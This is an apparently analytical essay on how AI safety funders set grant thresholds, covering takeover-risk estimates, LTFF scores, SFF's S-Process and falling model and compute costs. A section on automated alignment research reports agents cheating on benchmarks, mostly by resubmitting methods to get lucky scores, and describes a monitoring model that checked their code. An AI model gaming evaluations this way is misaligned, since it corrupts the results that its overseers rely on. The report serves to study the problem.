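A LessWrong post from July 2026, very probably by Stein-Perlman, who had answered Zhang in 2021, estimated that marginal donations to AI safety nonprofits reduce the probability of AI takeover by about 15 basis points per $1bn. Stein-Perlman says he does prioritization research for longtermist philanthropy. The post's sequence, *Shut Up and Multiply*, is by someone who does such research for AI safety donors and now focuses on buying computing power during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

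The post also scored spending in later periods, measured in today's money:

| When donors spend the money | Main use | Basis points per $1bn |
|---|---|---|
| Now | AI safety nonprofits | 15 |
| During an intelligence explosion | Computing power for AI labour and experiments | 4, or perhaps 10 with better investments |
| Afterwards | Gaining some control over how humanity uses resources in space | 5 |

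The author called several of these figures unstable. The last one assumes that a donor's share of world wealth first grows 150-fold through investment and that such control is for sale, which the author considers unlikely.

The 15 can't be compared directly with Stein-Perlman's 20 from 2021, because Zhang asked about all existential risk, while the 2026 post counts AI takeovers prevented, or other benefits judged equally good. Preventing a takeover lowers total existential risk only if the takeover would have destroyed most of humanity's potential and nothing else destroys it anyway. Suppose that 80% of takeovers would be that bad, and that after a prevented takeover there is still a 25% chance of another existential catastrophe. Then 15 basis points of takeover risk equal 15 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 9 basis points of existential risk. The post doesn't provide a conversion, so these percentages are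 only illustrative.

The figures within the post are easier to compare because they share a unit. They put the value of the last dollar donors will spend well below that of a marginal dollar today. According to the post, nonprofits will need only about $7bn in present value before superintelligence arrives, while AI safety donors will eventually have over $100bn, much of it from shareholders in the AI company Anthropic. Most of the money would therefore go to later uses. If those uses score 4, donors should already be funding nonprofits that score 5 or 6 instead of stopping at 15, and the post does conclude that donors are spending too little. If skilled investors can raise the later score to 10, there is much less reason to lower the threshold now.

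*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* gives a reason to doubt that better investments help so much. It assumes that a donor's impact depends on their share of all philanthropic money. Someone who gives $1bn this year might provide half of it. If they wait until their investment has grown tenfold, other donors' AI shares will have grown tenfold too, and their $10bn will be about 1% of a trillion dollars a year. On this argument, the last dollar spent will be worth much less than a dollar given today, so the current threshold should be looser. The argument is weaker if later donors give to other things or if some of the best opportunities only appear later.

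The average grant is also a misleading comparison, because a funder that used the sector's average as its threshold would reject almost every new grant. Stein-Perlman has valued a year of the whole AI safety nonprofit sector at about 50 billion times a marginal dollar. At 15 basis points per $1bn, that would be about 750 basis points a year. Based on the 2026 post's forecast that these nonprofits would receive roughly $1.6bn that year, the average dollar would do about 30 times as much good as the marginal one.

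### How the number ages

A project's score depends on an estimate of total risk. If total risk is R basis points, and a project costing C billion dollars removes a fraction f of it, the score is

R × f / C

If total existential risk is 10%, or 1,000 basis points, a $50m project that removes one ten-thousandth of it reduces risk by 0.1 basis points. That is 2 basis points per $1bn, just below Grilo's threshold of 2.17. If researchers then conclude that total risk is 20%, the same project removes 4 basis points per $1bn and easily meets the threshold. A fixed threshold therefore becomes easier to meet when estimates of total risk rise, even if the project and its cost stay the same.

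For a fund with a fixed budget for existential risk, this is like GiveWell's revised estimate for cash. Every score has doubled and the ranking is unchanged, so the threshold should double to about 4.3. If only the estimate for AI has risen, AI projects move up the ranking while pandemic projects keep the same scores, and the threshold should rise by less.

A donor who can move money between causes, however, should not double the threshold, because that would hide the reason to spend more on existential risk. If a basis point is still worth £4bn, projects that remove twice as many basis points for the same money are twice as good compared with malaria nets, so more of them should pass and the budget for existential risk should grow.

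But a basis-point reduction in risk may be worth less when risk estimates rise. If the chance of an existential catastrophe is one in six every century, humanity lasts about six centuries on average. At one in three, it lasts about three, so surviving this century is worth only half as much, which cancels out the doubled score. The projects have therefore become better value only if the extra risk is concentrated in this century. Many people who worry about AI believe it is, because they expect humanity to be much safer after the transition to advanced AI.

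The fraction of the risk that the project removes may also change. If the risk estimate rose because researchers found AI systems harder to control than they had thought, an existing research programme may solve less of the problem. If it rose because they expect advanced AI sooner, a ten-year training scheme may come too late to help. A funder should therefore re-estimate f before doubling any scores.

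Shorter timelines also change the value of other uses of the money. A reader of SoGive's post pointed out that saving a child's life usually adds about 40 years, but only five if everyone dies in five years. A health charity would then have to save lives for £625 each to be as cost-effective as it seemed at £5,000. The same reader thought that work on slowing AI down could remove a basis point of existential risk for $1m, or 1,000 per $1bn, which is 25 times the most optimistic answer from 2021.

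Estimates of what the last dollar achieves also go out of date when donors become richer or poorer. The 2021 answers came from a community that thought it had more money than it could spend well. If the collapse of FTX a year later more than doubled the correct cost-effectiveness threshold, as logarithmic returns imply, Zhang's $300m per basis point would fall below $150m. The answers that SoGive and Grilo collected don't include this correction.

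Good news for one donor group can push the threshold in both directions. According to *Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist philanthropy*, Anthropic's success would probably make it easier for donors to access good models and turn money into useful AI labour. But Anthropic would also do some of the easiest safety work itself, leaving harder work for everyone else.

### Fragile estimates and copied numbers

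Zhang called his figures very fragile from the start, and in September 2022 he added a stronger warning. He thought it reasonable to act roughly on them when time was short, partly because others had independently reached similar numbers. But he worried that writers would build on them and make them look better supported than they were. By then he saw more reasons to think he had underestimated the cost of reducing risk than overestimated it. He still leaned towards caution, because he considered overspending on marginal projects worse than underspending.

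The copying Zhang feared did happen to some extent. Grilo used Zhang's figure in his median, and SoGive built on both. SoGive reprinted Zhang's warning before basing its own threshold on the collected answers. Those six answers also contain less information than six independent estimates would, because they influenced one another. Zhang had published his bands alongside the question, and Stein-Perlman explicitly contrasted his own view with them.

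SoGive raised the more basic problem that most longtermist projects publish no cost-effectiveness estimate and outsiders have no reliable way to make one. Experience helps less than it does in global health, where researchers can count deaths. Stein-Perlman has observed that evaluating a past grant is often no easier than evaluating an application. A funder can therefore use the same threshold for ten years without learning whether its grants really scored 15 or 1.5.

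SoGive concluded that the numbers were too weak to guide the most important decisions and recommended a survey of funders, charities and experts. In the meantime, it suggested applying a threshold to broad categories of work instead of individual projects. This avoids some false precision, but a weak project can pass because it belongs to a good category.

Rough numbers can still settle cases that aren't close. A proposal that scores 0.01 per $1bn falls below even Cotra's floor, so a funder can turn it down without knowing which of the other estimates is right. A proposal that scores 3 is harder to judge because it passes Habryka's and SoGive's threshold of 1 but falls far below Stein-Perlman's 20. It also passes Grilo's 2.17, but would fall below that threshold if its true score were a third lower.

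## Thresholds without a single number: the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

A funder that trusts none of these estimates still has to accept some applications and reject others. Open Philanthropy made these decisions using tiers of past grants, which it kept private. Two other funders of AI safety work, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have published more about how they decide, and they don't use a figure for good done per dollar either. The Long-Term Future Fund describes its threshold by example, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses an algorithm to calculate a cutoff in each round.

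### Scores and invented grants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started in 2017 and made small grants to individuals and new projects, mostly for work on AI risk. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 applications and funded 263, with an average grant of about $35,000. One fund manager examined each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund made the grant if the average was above a threshold, which was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023.

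A score such as 2.9 is hard for a donor to interpret, so in August 2023 Linchuan Zhang and his colleague Caleb Parikh translated the scores into descriptions of grants. They ranked the previous six months' applications by average score, added up the costs from the top, and grouped the applications by the budget needed to reach them. They then drew applications at random from each group and blended them into fictional but representative grants.

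| Money for six months | Threshold score | An invented grant that this budget would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | $55,000 for a theoretical computer scientist to spend a year looking for new ways in which advanced models fail |
| $1m | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine learning researcher to spend a year on a new way of studying what happens inside AI models |
| $5m | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher for nine months |
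| $7.5m | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer scientist whose previous grant produced little to spend a year moving into a more theoretical field |
| $10m | Below 2.0 | $2,000 for a doctoral student to present a paper that the fund's managers don't consider impactful |

Grants of the same size and on the same subject can rank far apart on this list. Two of the invented grants pay $40,000 for AI safety work at prominent research institutions. One supports a vital senior contractor for four months, and the fund would make it even with a budget of $100,000. The other supports a junior software engineer for six months, and the fund would need a budget of $10m to make it. Zhang and Parikh warned that their descriptions left out much of what the fund knew about each applicant, and discouraged people from tailoring proposals to the top tiers.

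The scores can't replace the descriptions, because fund managers used them mainly to express how likely a grant was to reach the threshold, not how much good it would do per dollar. A score of 4 therefore doesn't mean that a grant is twice as good as one scored 2. Managers also scored carefully only when a grant was close to the threshold. Because they knew where the threshold was, a 2.5 may have meant something different after it changed.

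### A threshold that followed donations

When Zhang and Parikh wrote, the fund had about $1m in reserves and promised funding for the next six months and wanted $5m. Donations were unusually low and applications were unusually numerous and good, both of which were reasons for a stricter threshold. Funding everything above the old threshold of 2.0 would have cost about $7.5m for six months, more than the fund had spent in any six months under that threshold.

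According to Zhang, many applicants close to the threshold were students or recent graduates of leading universities who wanted to do independent research. They showed some ability and commitment but nothing exceptional, and their proposals didn't excite the fund's managers. He thought the median application of this kind would have just passed at the old threshold of 2.0 but narrowly failed after the fund raised it to 2.5 in November 2022.

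The fund chose to even out its spending over months but generally not over years. After a windfall it would look for more applications and loosen its threshold, and after a bad year it would tighten it. GiveWell holds money back in good years to avoid such changes in its threshold. Zhang and Parikh explained that their fund had no expertise in deciding when to spend, that individuals and large foundations could invest the money better in the meantime, and that donors had objected to funds that paid out slowly.

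Those are fair reasons for a small fund, but the policy exposes applicants to swings in donations. Open Philanthropy's matching made those swings larger. It was adding $2 for every $1 from other donors, so a donor who withheld $1 reduced the budget by $3.

### When the examples get old

By the end of 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund had published another list, of nine fictionalised applications that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. The smallest was for $6,000, to let someone with a full-time job spend weekends replacing small parts of a language model with readable code. Another was for $60,000 for a six-month study of deception in language models, and a third was for $175,000 for three years of doctoral research on predicting the behaviour of AI systems.

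This list has no scores or budget tiers, and it doesn't identify which of the nine passed. A reader asked which had, and whether the rejected applicants would have succeeded if they had asked for 10% to 25% less. Without the budget or the scores, an applicant also couldn't compare the two sets of examples to tell whether the threshold had become stricter or looser since 2023.

Like Open Philanthropy's private examples, these can go out of date. If the master's graduate in the 2023 list now needed $100,000 instead of $75,000, the grant would do 25% less good per dollar and might fail a threshold it used to meet. But if every applicant's costs and the fund's budget had also risen by a third, the ranking would be the same and the grant would still pass. An applicant who has only the old example can't tell which has happened. Projects can also lose value. The later list includes $65,000 for a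 test of whether language models pursue goals, and once someone has built a good one, a second is worth less.

In the summer of 2026, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced that they would close it. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that other funders now make many similar grants, that the managers have other valuable work to do, and that unusual grants caused legal difficulties. The fund had about $3.7m left. Spending that much quickly on a shrinking pool of applicants could have forced it to lower its threshold a lot. Instead, it set aside about $2.8m for existing applications and other longtermist projects, most of it to go through a platform shared with other funders, and gave the rest to a successor. The managers expected to finish without significantly lowering their threshold, but did not say what score that threshold corresponded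 to at the time.

EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, calls the successor the Transformative AI Fund and expects most of its grants to be below $150,000. It plans to publish quarterly reports describing representative grants and the reasons for them. These would solve much of the problem of outdated examples. But if the reports describe only successful applications, readers won't learn how narrowly those projects passed.

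### Letting the budget set the cutoff

The shared platform uses a procedure that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, developed with others for his own giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which organises much of that giving, calls it the S-Process, short for "simulation process". The main steps are:

1. The fund recruits a group of evaluators, six in late 2023 and twelve in 2025.
2. For each application they assess, the evaluators draw a curve that shows how much good the next dollar would do once the applicant has received a given amount.
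3. An algorithm takes turns among the evaluators. At each turn it allocates some money to the applicant whose next dollar that evaluator values most.
4. The evaluators discuss the results and revise their curves, and the algorithm recalculates the grants.
5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators themselves, which determine how much money follows each one's judgement. He can then adjust the final amounts.

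In a simple example, one evaluator has $800,000 to divide between two applicants, A and B. The evaluator thinks that A's first dollars do 10 units of good per $100,000, and that this figure falls by 1 for every $100,000 A receives. For B, the evaluator's estimate starts at 6 and falls by 0.5 for every $100,000 B receives.

A is the better use of money until it has $400,000, when its next dollar does as much good as B's first. From then on the algorithm funds both and keeps their marginal values equal. A's value falls twice as fast, so B gets $2 for every $1 that goes to A. Of the remaining $400,000, A receives $133,000 and B receives $267,000. That leaves A with $533,000 in total and B with $267,000, and both curves end at the same height:

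- A: 10 − 5.33 × 1 = 4.67
- B: 6 − 2.67 × 0.5 = 4.67

Together the two grants do about 53 units of good. Giving the whole $800,000 to A would have done only 48, because A's last dollars would have added 2 units per $100,000, while B's first dollars would have added 6.

Nobody chose 4.67 as a threshold. It is the budget-clearing threshold for these two curves, and the algorithm finds a new one whenever the budget changes:

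| Budget | A receives | B receives | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 | 6 |
| $800,000 | $533,000 | $267,000 | 4.67 |
| $1.2m | $667,000 | $533,000 | 3.33 |
| $1.6m | $800,000 | $800,000 | 2 |

The adjustment is automatic but uneven. If the budget falls from $1.6m to $800,000, A loses a third of its grant and B loses two-thirds. If the budget halves again, B gets nothing.

Tallinn has said that the process has no hard cutoff, because it uses combined marginal value functions instead of yes-or-no decisions on whole grants. He was responding to a suggestion that evaluators had been unable to fund grants they wanted to make. In the example, the evaluator would see some value in giving both applicants more at any budget below $2.2m, so there is no separate list of approved but unfunded grants. An applicant can still face a hard cutoff, though. For example, a third applicant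 whose first dollars were worth 4 units per $100,000 would get nothing until the budget passed $1m.

Smooth curves also imply that an applicant can use any sum. With a budget of $500,000, B would get $67,000, which may be useless if its project needs $120,000 to employ a researcher for a year. Tallinn can correct cases like this at the end, but the grant then depends on his judgement rather than the algorithm.

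The process can compare spending now with saving. One early round included an imaginary applicant called "hold", representing money kept for later rounds. If the evaluator in the example values saved money at a constant 5 units per $100,000, A gets $500,000, B gets $200,000 and the funder keeps $100,000. A larger budget would only add to the savings, and the cutoff would stay at 5. This gives the funder a value-based threshold like the one Karnofsky thought better in principle, if someone can estimate what a saved dollar will do.

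### Evaluators who disagree

With more than one evaluator, there is usually no single cutoff. Suppose two evaluators control $400,000 each. The first has the curves in the example, while the second thinks only B is worth funding. The first gives everything to A, and the second gives everything to B. By the first evaluator's curves, additional funding is now worth 6 units per $100,000 at A and only 4 at B, so the first would like to move money from B to A, while the second would like to move it from A to B.

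The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. In 2025 it had a main group of evaluators and two smaller groups, one focused on freedom and the other on fairness. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the freedom group recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligent AI. The main group recommended $46,000 and the fairness group recommended nothing. An organisation's grant can therefore depend heavily on who is evaluating that year, even if its work and the fund's total budget stay the same.

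The fund partly offsets this with a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves. It accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a safety research organisation, but only about a tenth of all the money in the round.

Each evaluator's curves also have their own scale, and doubling every number would double the cutoff without changing any grant. Cutoffs therefore can't be meaningfully compared between evaluators or years, or with a figure like GiveWell's 6x, without a shared reference point.

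Mistakes in the relative heights of the curves do change the grants. If B's first dollars are worth 7 units per $100,000 instead of 6, B should have received $333,000, a quarter more than it got. An evaluator could easily make an error of that size when assessing a new organisation. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, which announced a related programme in 2023, describes the programme's allocation method as using "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible assumptions".

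Applicants can also influence the curves. In the example, B's curve reaches zero at $1.2m. If B convinces the evaluator that it could usefully spend up to $2.4m, its curve starts at the same height but falls half as fast. B's grant then rises from $267,000 to $320,000, and A loses the difference. That is the right result if B can use the extra money, but B would gain just as much if it had exaggerated its request.

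### What applicants can plan by

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $10m to $20m in 2025 but recommended $34.3m. About $9.7m of that depended on matching money from outside donors, but the rest was still above the estimate. The freedom and fairness groups each had an estimate of $2m to $4m, but the freedom group recommended $14m and the fairness group $1.8m. Since Tallinn can adjust grants after seeing the evaluations, the budget probably depends in part on how good the applications look. That is reasonable for a funder with savings, but it makes the cutoff harder to predict than the table for A and B suggests.

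The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimates a total of $14m to $28m for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. If the budget in the example were equally uncertain, from $800,000 to $1.6m, B could expect anything between $267,000 and $800,000, even if it knew the evaluator's curves. Real applicants don't know those curves, and the fund doesn't advise them on their chances. A round takes six to eight months, and organisations that applied by the April deadline could expect any money before the end of the year.

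Smaller advance payments, called Speculation Grants, help organisations while they wait. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. An advance can cover a few months' salaries, but it is little help in working out how many people an organisation can afford to hire next year.

Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) introduces the platform that will distribute most of the LTFF's remaining money. The platform extends the S-Process to many funders, with a round planned every three months. Habryka expected funders to distribute $15m to $25m in the first round, with recommendations due by 22 October 2026. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one funder is giving $2m in total and another $1m, and both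 want a project to receive $90,000, the first pays $60,000 and the second pays $30,000.

Habryka sees it as an advantage that the system can reallocate money immediately when a funder's budget or preferences change. Funders can join or withdraw until they lock in their decisions at the end of the round, so the cutoff can move until then. Shorter rounds will at least let applicants learn the result sooner. The platform could also borrow from the LTFF's 2023 list by publishing a few invented applications from just above and below the cutoff after each round, along with what each would have received if the budget had been half or twice as large. The software already simulates different budgets, so most of the extra work would be disguising the applicants.

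## Compute, salaries and automated research: when the costs of AI safety work change

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's algorithm finds a new cutoff whenever the budget changes, but it doesn't update the evaluators' curves, which rest on assumptions about what each applicant's work will cost. AI safety projects spend most of their money on researchers and computing power. Some uses of AI models have become more than ten times cheaper within a year, while Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget more for salaries. Models have also started to do some of the research, for a few dollars an hour. A threshold from a year ago can therefore be wrong even if the budget and the list of applicants haven't changed.

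### The price of using AI models

Safety researchers test AI models and use them as tools, for example to write code or grade thousands of conversations. They usually pay by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured how fast the price per token fell for a given level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and performance levels, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

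Many buyers save less than this, because newer models often write far more text before they answer. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the per-token data as imperfect evidence. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

Two studies measured the fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, counting the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that this cost fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) put the fall at 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in maths, science and games. The economist Alex Tabarrok gives an example in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026). In January 2025,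 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a hard science test for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model scored about the same for $0.0004 a question.

The fall in the price of a given score may be slowing. *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, an article on Roodman's report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, puts the fall at 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years. Even at 32% a quarter, the price drops to just over a fifth of its starting level within a year.

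A project saves this much only if it keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model and the benchmark resembles its own work. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle on other tasks.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from the models on sale instead of following the cheapest one. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at fixed capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The list prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year, so a project that never switched models would have saved very little. The index fell in steps, when new models came out, and did not fall between January and July 2026.

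A project's budget depends more on the price of a completed task than on the price of a token. Zhu could not tell whether the price per task had risen or fallen. The data on how many tokens each model uses per task came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. Two of the three resulting series rise and one falls, but each is uncertain enough that the true trend could go either way. Zhu withdrew the result in an earlier version for this reason. Zhu's findings don't refute the 13-fold figure, because the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that Roodman's analysis identified as the cheapest at some level of performance.

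By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rises 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. Suppose two projects each spend $100,000 a year on model use. One can use any model that sorts conversations reliably, so it will spend $20,000 next year if the price of that capability falls 5-fold. The other tests each new frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and its bill will reach $300,000 if the cost of running those models triples.

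The table applies one year of each price change to a project that spends 70% of its budget on salaries and 30% on model use, assuming salaries and the amount of work stay the same.

| What the project buys | Price of model use after a year | Total cost of the project |
|---|---|---|
| The same model as before | 7% lower | 0.98 times |
| Typical models at fixed capability, per token | 40% lower | 0.88 times |
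| A fixed benchmark score, as cheaply as possible | 5 to 13 times lower | 0.76 to 0.72 times |
| Runs of the newest models | 3 to 18 times higher | 1.6 to 6.1 times |

A 13-fold fall in the price of model use would save this project little more than a 5-fold fall, because salaries keep its total cost above 70% of the original. After a 10-fold fall, model use makes up only 4% of the project's spending, so another 10-fold fall would hardly affect the total. A funder therefore learns more by asking a grantee which models it needs than by refining an estimate of the price trend.

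### The price of researchers

Coefficient Giving wants its grantees to be able to pay enough to compete for top talent. It also thinks that many people, especially staff at frontier AI companies, could have more impact by starting their own projects. Nonprofits are therefore competing for some of the same people as companies whose revenue is growing at an unprecedented rate. When those companies raise their pay, a nonprofit's costs can rise even if its work doesn't change and wages in the rest of the economy stay the same.

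Expanding an organisation can cost more than the new hires' salaries. Suppose an organisation employs ten researchers at $200,000 each and has to offer $240,000 to attract an eleventh. If it then gives everyone the same raise, its salary bill goes from $2m to $2.64m, so adding the eleventh researcher costs $640,000. A funder that divides the new total by eleven will get $240,000 and greatly overestimate the expansion's value for money. But if two of the original ten would have left without a raise, the grant also pays to keep them.

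Higher pay can make research cheaper. If a 20% higher salary attracts someone who gets 30% more done, the cost per unit of work falls by about 8%. A funder should ask what a grantee expects to gain from higher pay before treating a raise as a price increase. When every nonprofit raises pay just to keep its current staff, research costs more without more getting done.

### Research done by models

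Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do a type of safety research that usually takes up skilled people's time. The aim was to retrain a small model so that it showed less of some unwanted behaviour, without making it less capable. They studied ten such behaviours, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each one, they ran this procedure:

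1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one specialised chip.
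5. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.
6. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

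The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while each of the agents' results was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. In a separate test that was fairer to the human ideas, agents that started from a human idea and developed it did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

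An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost $128. The researchers' time cost up to $33,600 in total, or $4,800 for each of the seven behaviours. By this measure, the agents were almost 40 times cheaper.

The saving on a whole project would be much smaller. The $128 leaves out the training chips, the monitoring and the work of building and validating the benchmarks. Suppose the benchmarks for one behaviour take people 200 hours at $150 an hour, or $30,000. The project then costs up to $34,800 with human ideas and about $30,100 with agents, a saving of at most 13%.

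Checking automated research can cost more than producing it. Chen and colleagues found that 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. They caught these cases partly because they had clear benchmarks and fixed rules. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research has no such test. Automated work in those areas could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

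The relevant price is therefore

cost per useful result = (cost of the work + cost of checking it) / share of results that are useful

Suppose a study by people costs $50,000, including checks, and three in five are useful. Each useful result then costs about $83,000. Suppose an automated study costs $1,000 to run and $20,000 to check, and one in five is useful. Each useful result then costs $105,000, even though the study itself costs less than half as much. The true cost per useful result is higher still if some results that pass the check are wrong and other researchers rely on them.

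Cheap automated research can also change the value of other projects. Funding people to search by hand for the same training methods now adds little to what agents can find for a few hundred dollars. But a good new benchmark has become more valuable, because agents can use it to test 150 methods in two days.

### How far the threshold should move

For a first estimate, suppose that all costs change by the same proportion and that value per dollar falls smoothly as a field receives more money. If cumulative spending is x, the next dollar is worth

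k × x^(−a)

The constant k sets the scale, and a measures how steeply returns fall. Each 1% of extra spending lowers the value of the next dollar by about a%. With a = 1, returns are logarithmic, as in the earlier estimates for Open Philanthropy.

Now multiply all costs by c. Spending x pays for only as much work as x/c used to, and each dollar buys 1/c as much as before. The next dollar is therefore worth

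(1/c) × k × (x/c)^(−a) = k × x^(−a) × c^(a − 1)

If the budget is also multiplied by b, the correct threshold, in value per dollar, is multiplied by

b^(−a) × c^(a − 1)

| Change | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs halve, same budget | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Costs rise 20%, same budget | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Budget doubles, same costs | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Budget doubles and costs halve | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
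| Budget and costs both rise 20% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Halving costs affects the threshold in two opposing ways. Every existing grant does twice as much good per dollar, which pushes the threshold up. Those grants also need only half the money, so the funder spends the rest on projects it used to reject, which pushes the threshold down. If these projects are nearly as good as the old ones, the threshold should rise, by 41% for a = 0.5. If they are much worse, the marginal grant does less good per dollar than before, even at the lower prices, and the threshold should fall, by 29% for a = 1.5. With logarithmic returns, the two effects cancel.

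The six projects from the first example show how steep returns can be. If their costs halve, each needs $5m and a $30m budget pays for all six. The marginal grant is then F, at 4 units per $1m, so the threshold falls from 8 to 4, which matches the formula with a = 2. If costs double instead, the correct threshold is 5, which matches the formula with a ≈ 0.3. The same list can have very different values of a depending on whether costs rise or fall, so a funder should estimate the steepness of returns around its own marginal grant.

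Few funders publish enough for outsiders to do this. GiveWell's first-year estimate for its move from 8x to 6x implies that a is about 3, though the long-run figure is probably lower. If a is 3 and GiveWell's costs halved, it would cut its threshold to a quarter of the current level.

The formula also assumes that grantees do the same work as before and need less money for it. They may instead keep the money and do more. If each of the six projects still takes $10m but does twice as much good with it, the budget again pays for A, B and C, and the threshold doubles to 16. Halving the costs can therefore move the threshold from 8 down to 4 or up to 16, depending on whether grantees return the savings or find equally good uses for them.

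AI safety grantees seem more likely to keep the money. Coefficient Giving has encouraged them to propose larger computing budgets, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose even as it became cheaper to reach a given score. But the extra experiments grantees run with the savings will probably be less useful than the original ones, so the threshold should be between the two extremes. A funder can narrow the range by asking each grantee what it would do if the price of computing halved.

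### When prices move in different directions

A single multiplier is much less useful when salaries and computing prices move apart. Suppose salaries rise by 20% and the price of computing halves. A policy group spends 80% of its budget on salaries and 20% on computing, while a group that runs large experiments does the reverse. For the same work, their costs change by

- Policy group: 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.06
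- Experimental group: 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64

If both groups did 10 units of good per $1m a year ago, the policy group now does 9.4 and the experimental group 15.6, about two-thirds more. If the threshold is still 10, the policy group narrowly misses it, although its work is as good as before.

An average can hide these changes. If a fund spends 70% of its grant money on salaries and 30% on computing, and salaries rise by 20% while computing prices halve, its overall costs are 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.99 times the old ones. A price index would show almost no change, and the fund might conclude that it had nothing to update.

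The calculation assumes that each group keeps buying the same mix. The policy group might instead leave one position unfilled and use models for the routine part of that job. If its original budget was $1m, the same mix would cost $1.06m after the price changes, with $960,000 for salaries and $100,000 for computing. If the group can save $240,000 in salaries by spending another $100,000 on model use, its total cost falls to $920,000. It then does 10.9 units per $1m and passes, as long as the automated work is as good as the work it replaces. Projects differ in how easily they can make this switch. A group that meets with officials needs people for most of its work, while a group that reviews thousands of documents may be able to automate more.

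A funder also shouldn't apply the same multiplier to all computing costs, because a 13-fold fall may not apply to rented chips. Researchers who train models from scratch pay for time on specialised chips, and don't benefit directly when a company sells access to its own model more cheaply. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell about six times as fast as the historical price of computing. However, the historical series ends in 2001, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, so it is weak evidence about chip prices today.

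The cost of automated research relative to human labour matters more than the price per token. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the length of tasks that models could complete for less than a set fraction of what a person would charge. That length grew about as fast with the cost limit as without it. So although the newest models cost more to run, a project on a modest budget may still be able to give models longer tasks each year.

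### Waiting for lower prices

When prices fall quickly, a funder has a reason to delay. Epoch AI uses the example of a software task that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it. If prices fall 10-fold a year, the same task costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

Waiting makes sense if the money saved does more good elsewhere than the delay loses. Suppose the task is worth 1 unit today and the funder's threshold is 8 units per $1m. Paying $50,000 now means giving up 0.4 units elsewhere, for a net gain of 0.6. Paying $5,000 next year means giving up only 0.04, so waiting is better if the result will still be worth more than 0.64 units. A general tool for reading models' internal workings could keep nearly all its value, but a safety test for a model that companies will have replaced by then might be worth less than 0.64.

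Waiting a second year saves only another $4,500, or 0.036 units, so it is rarely worthwhile unless the result would lose almost no value from the delay.

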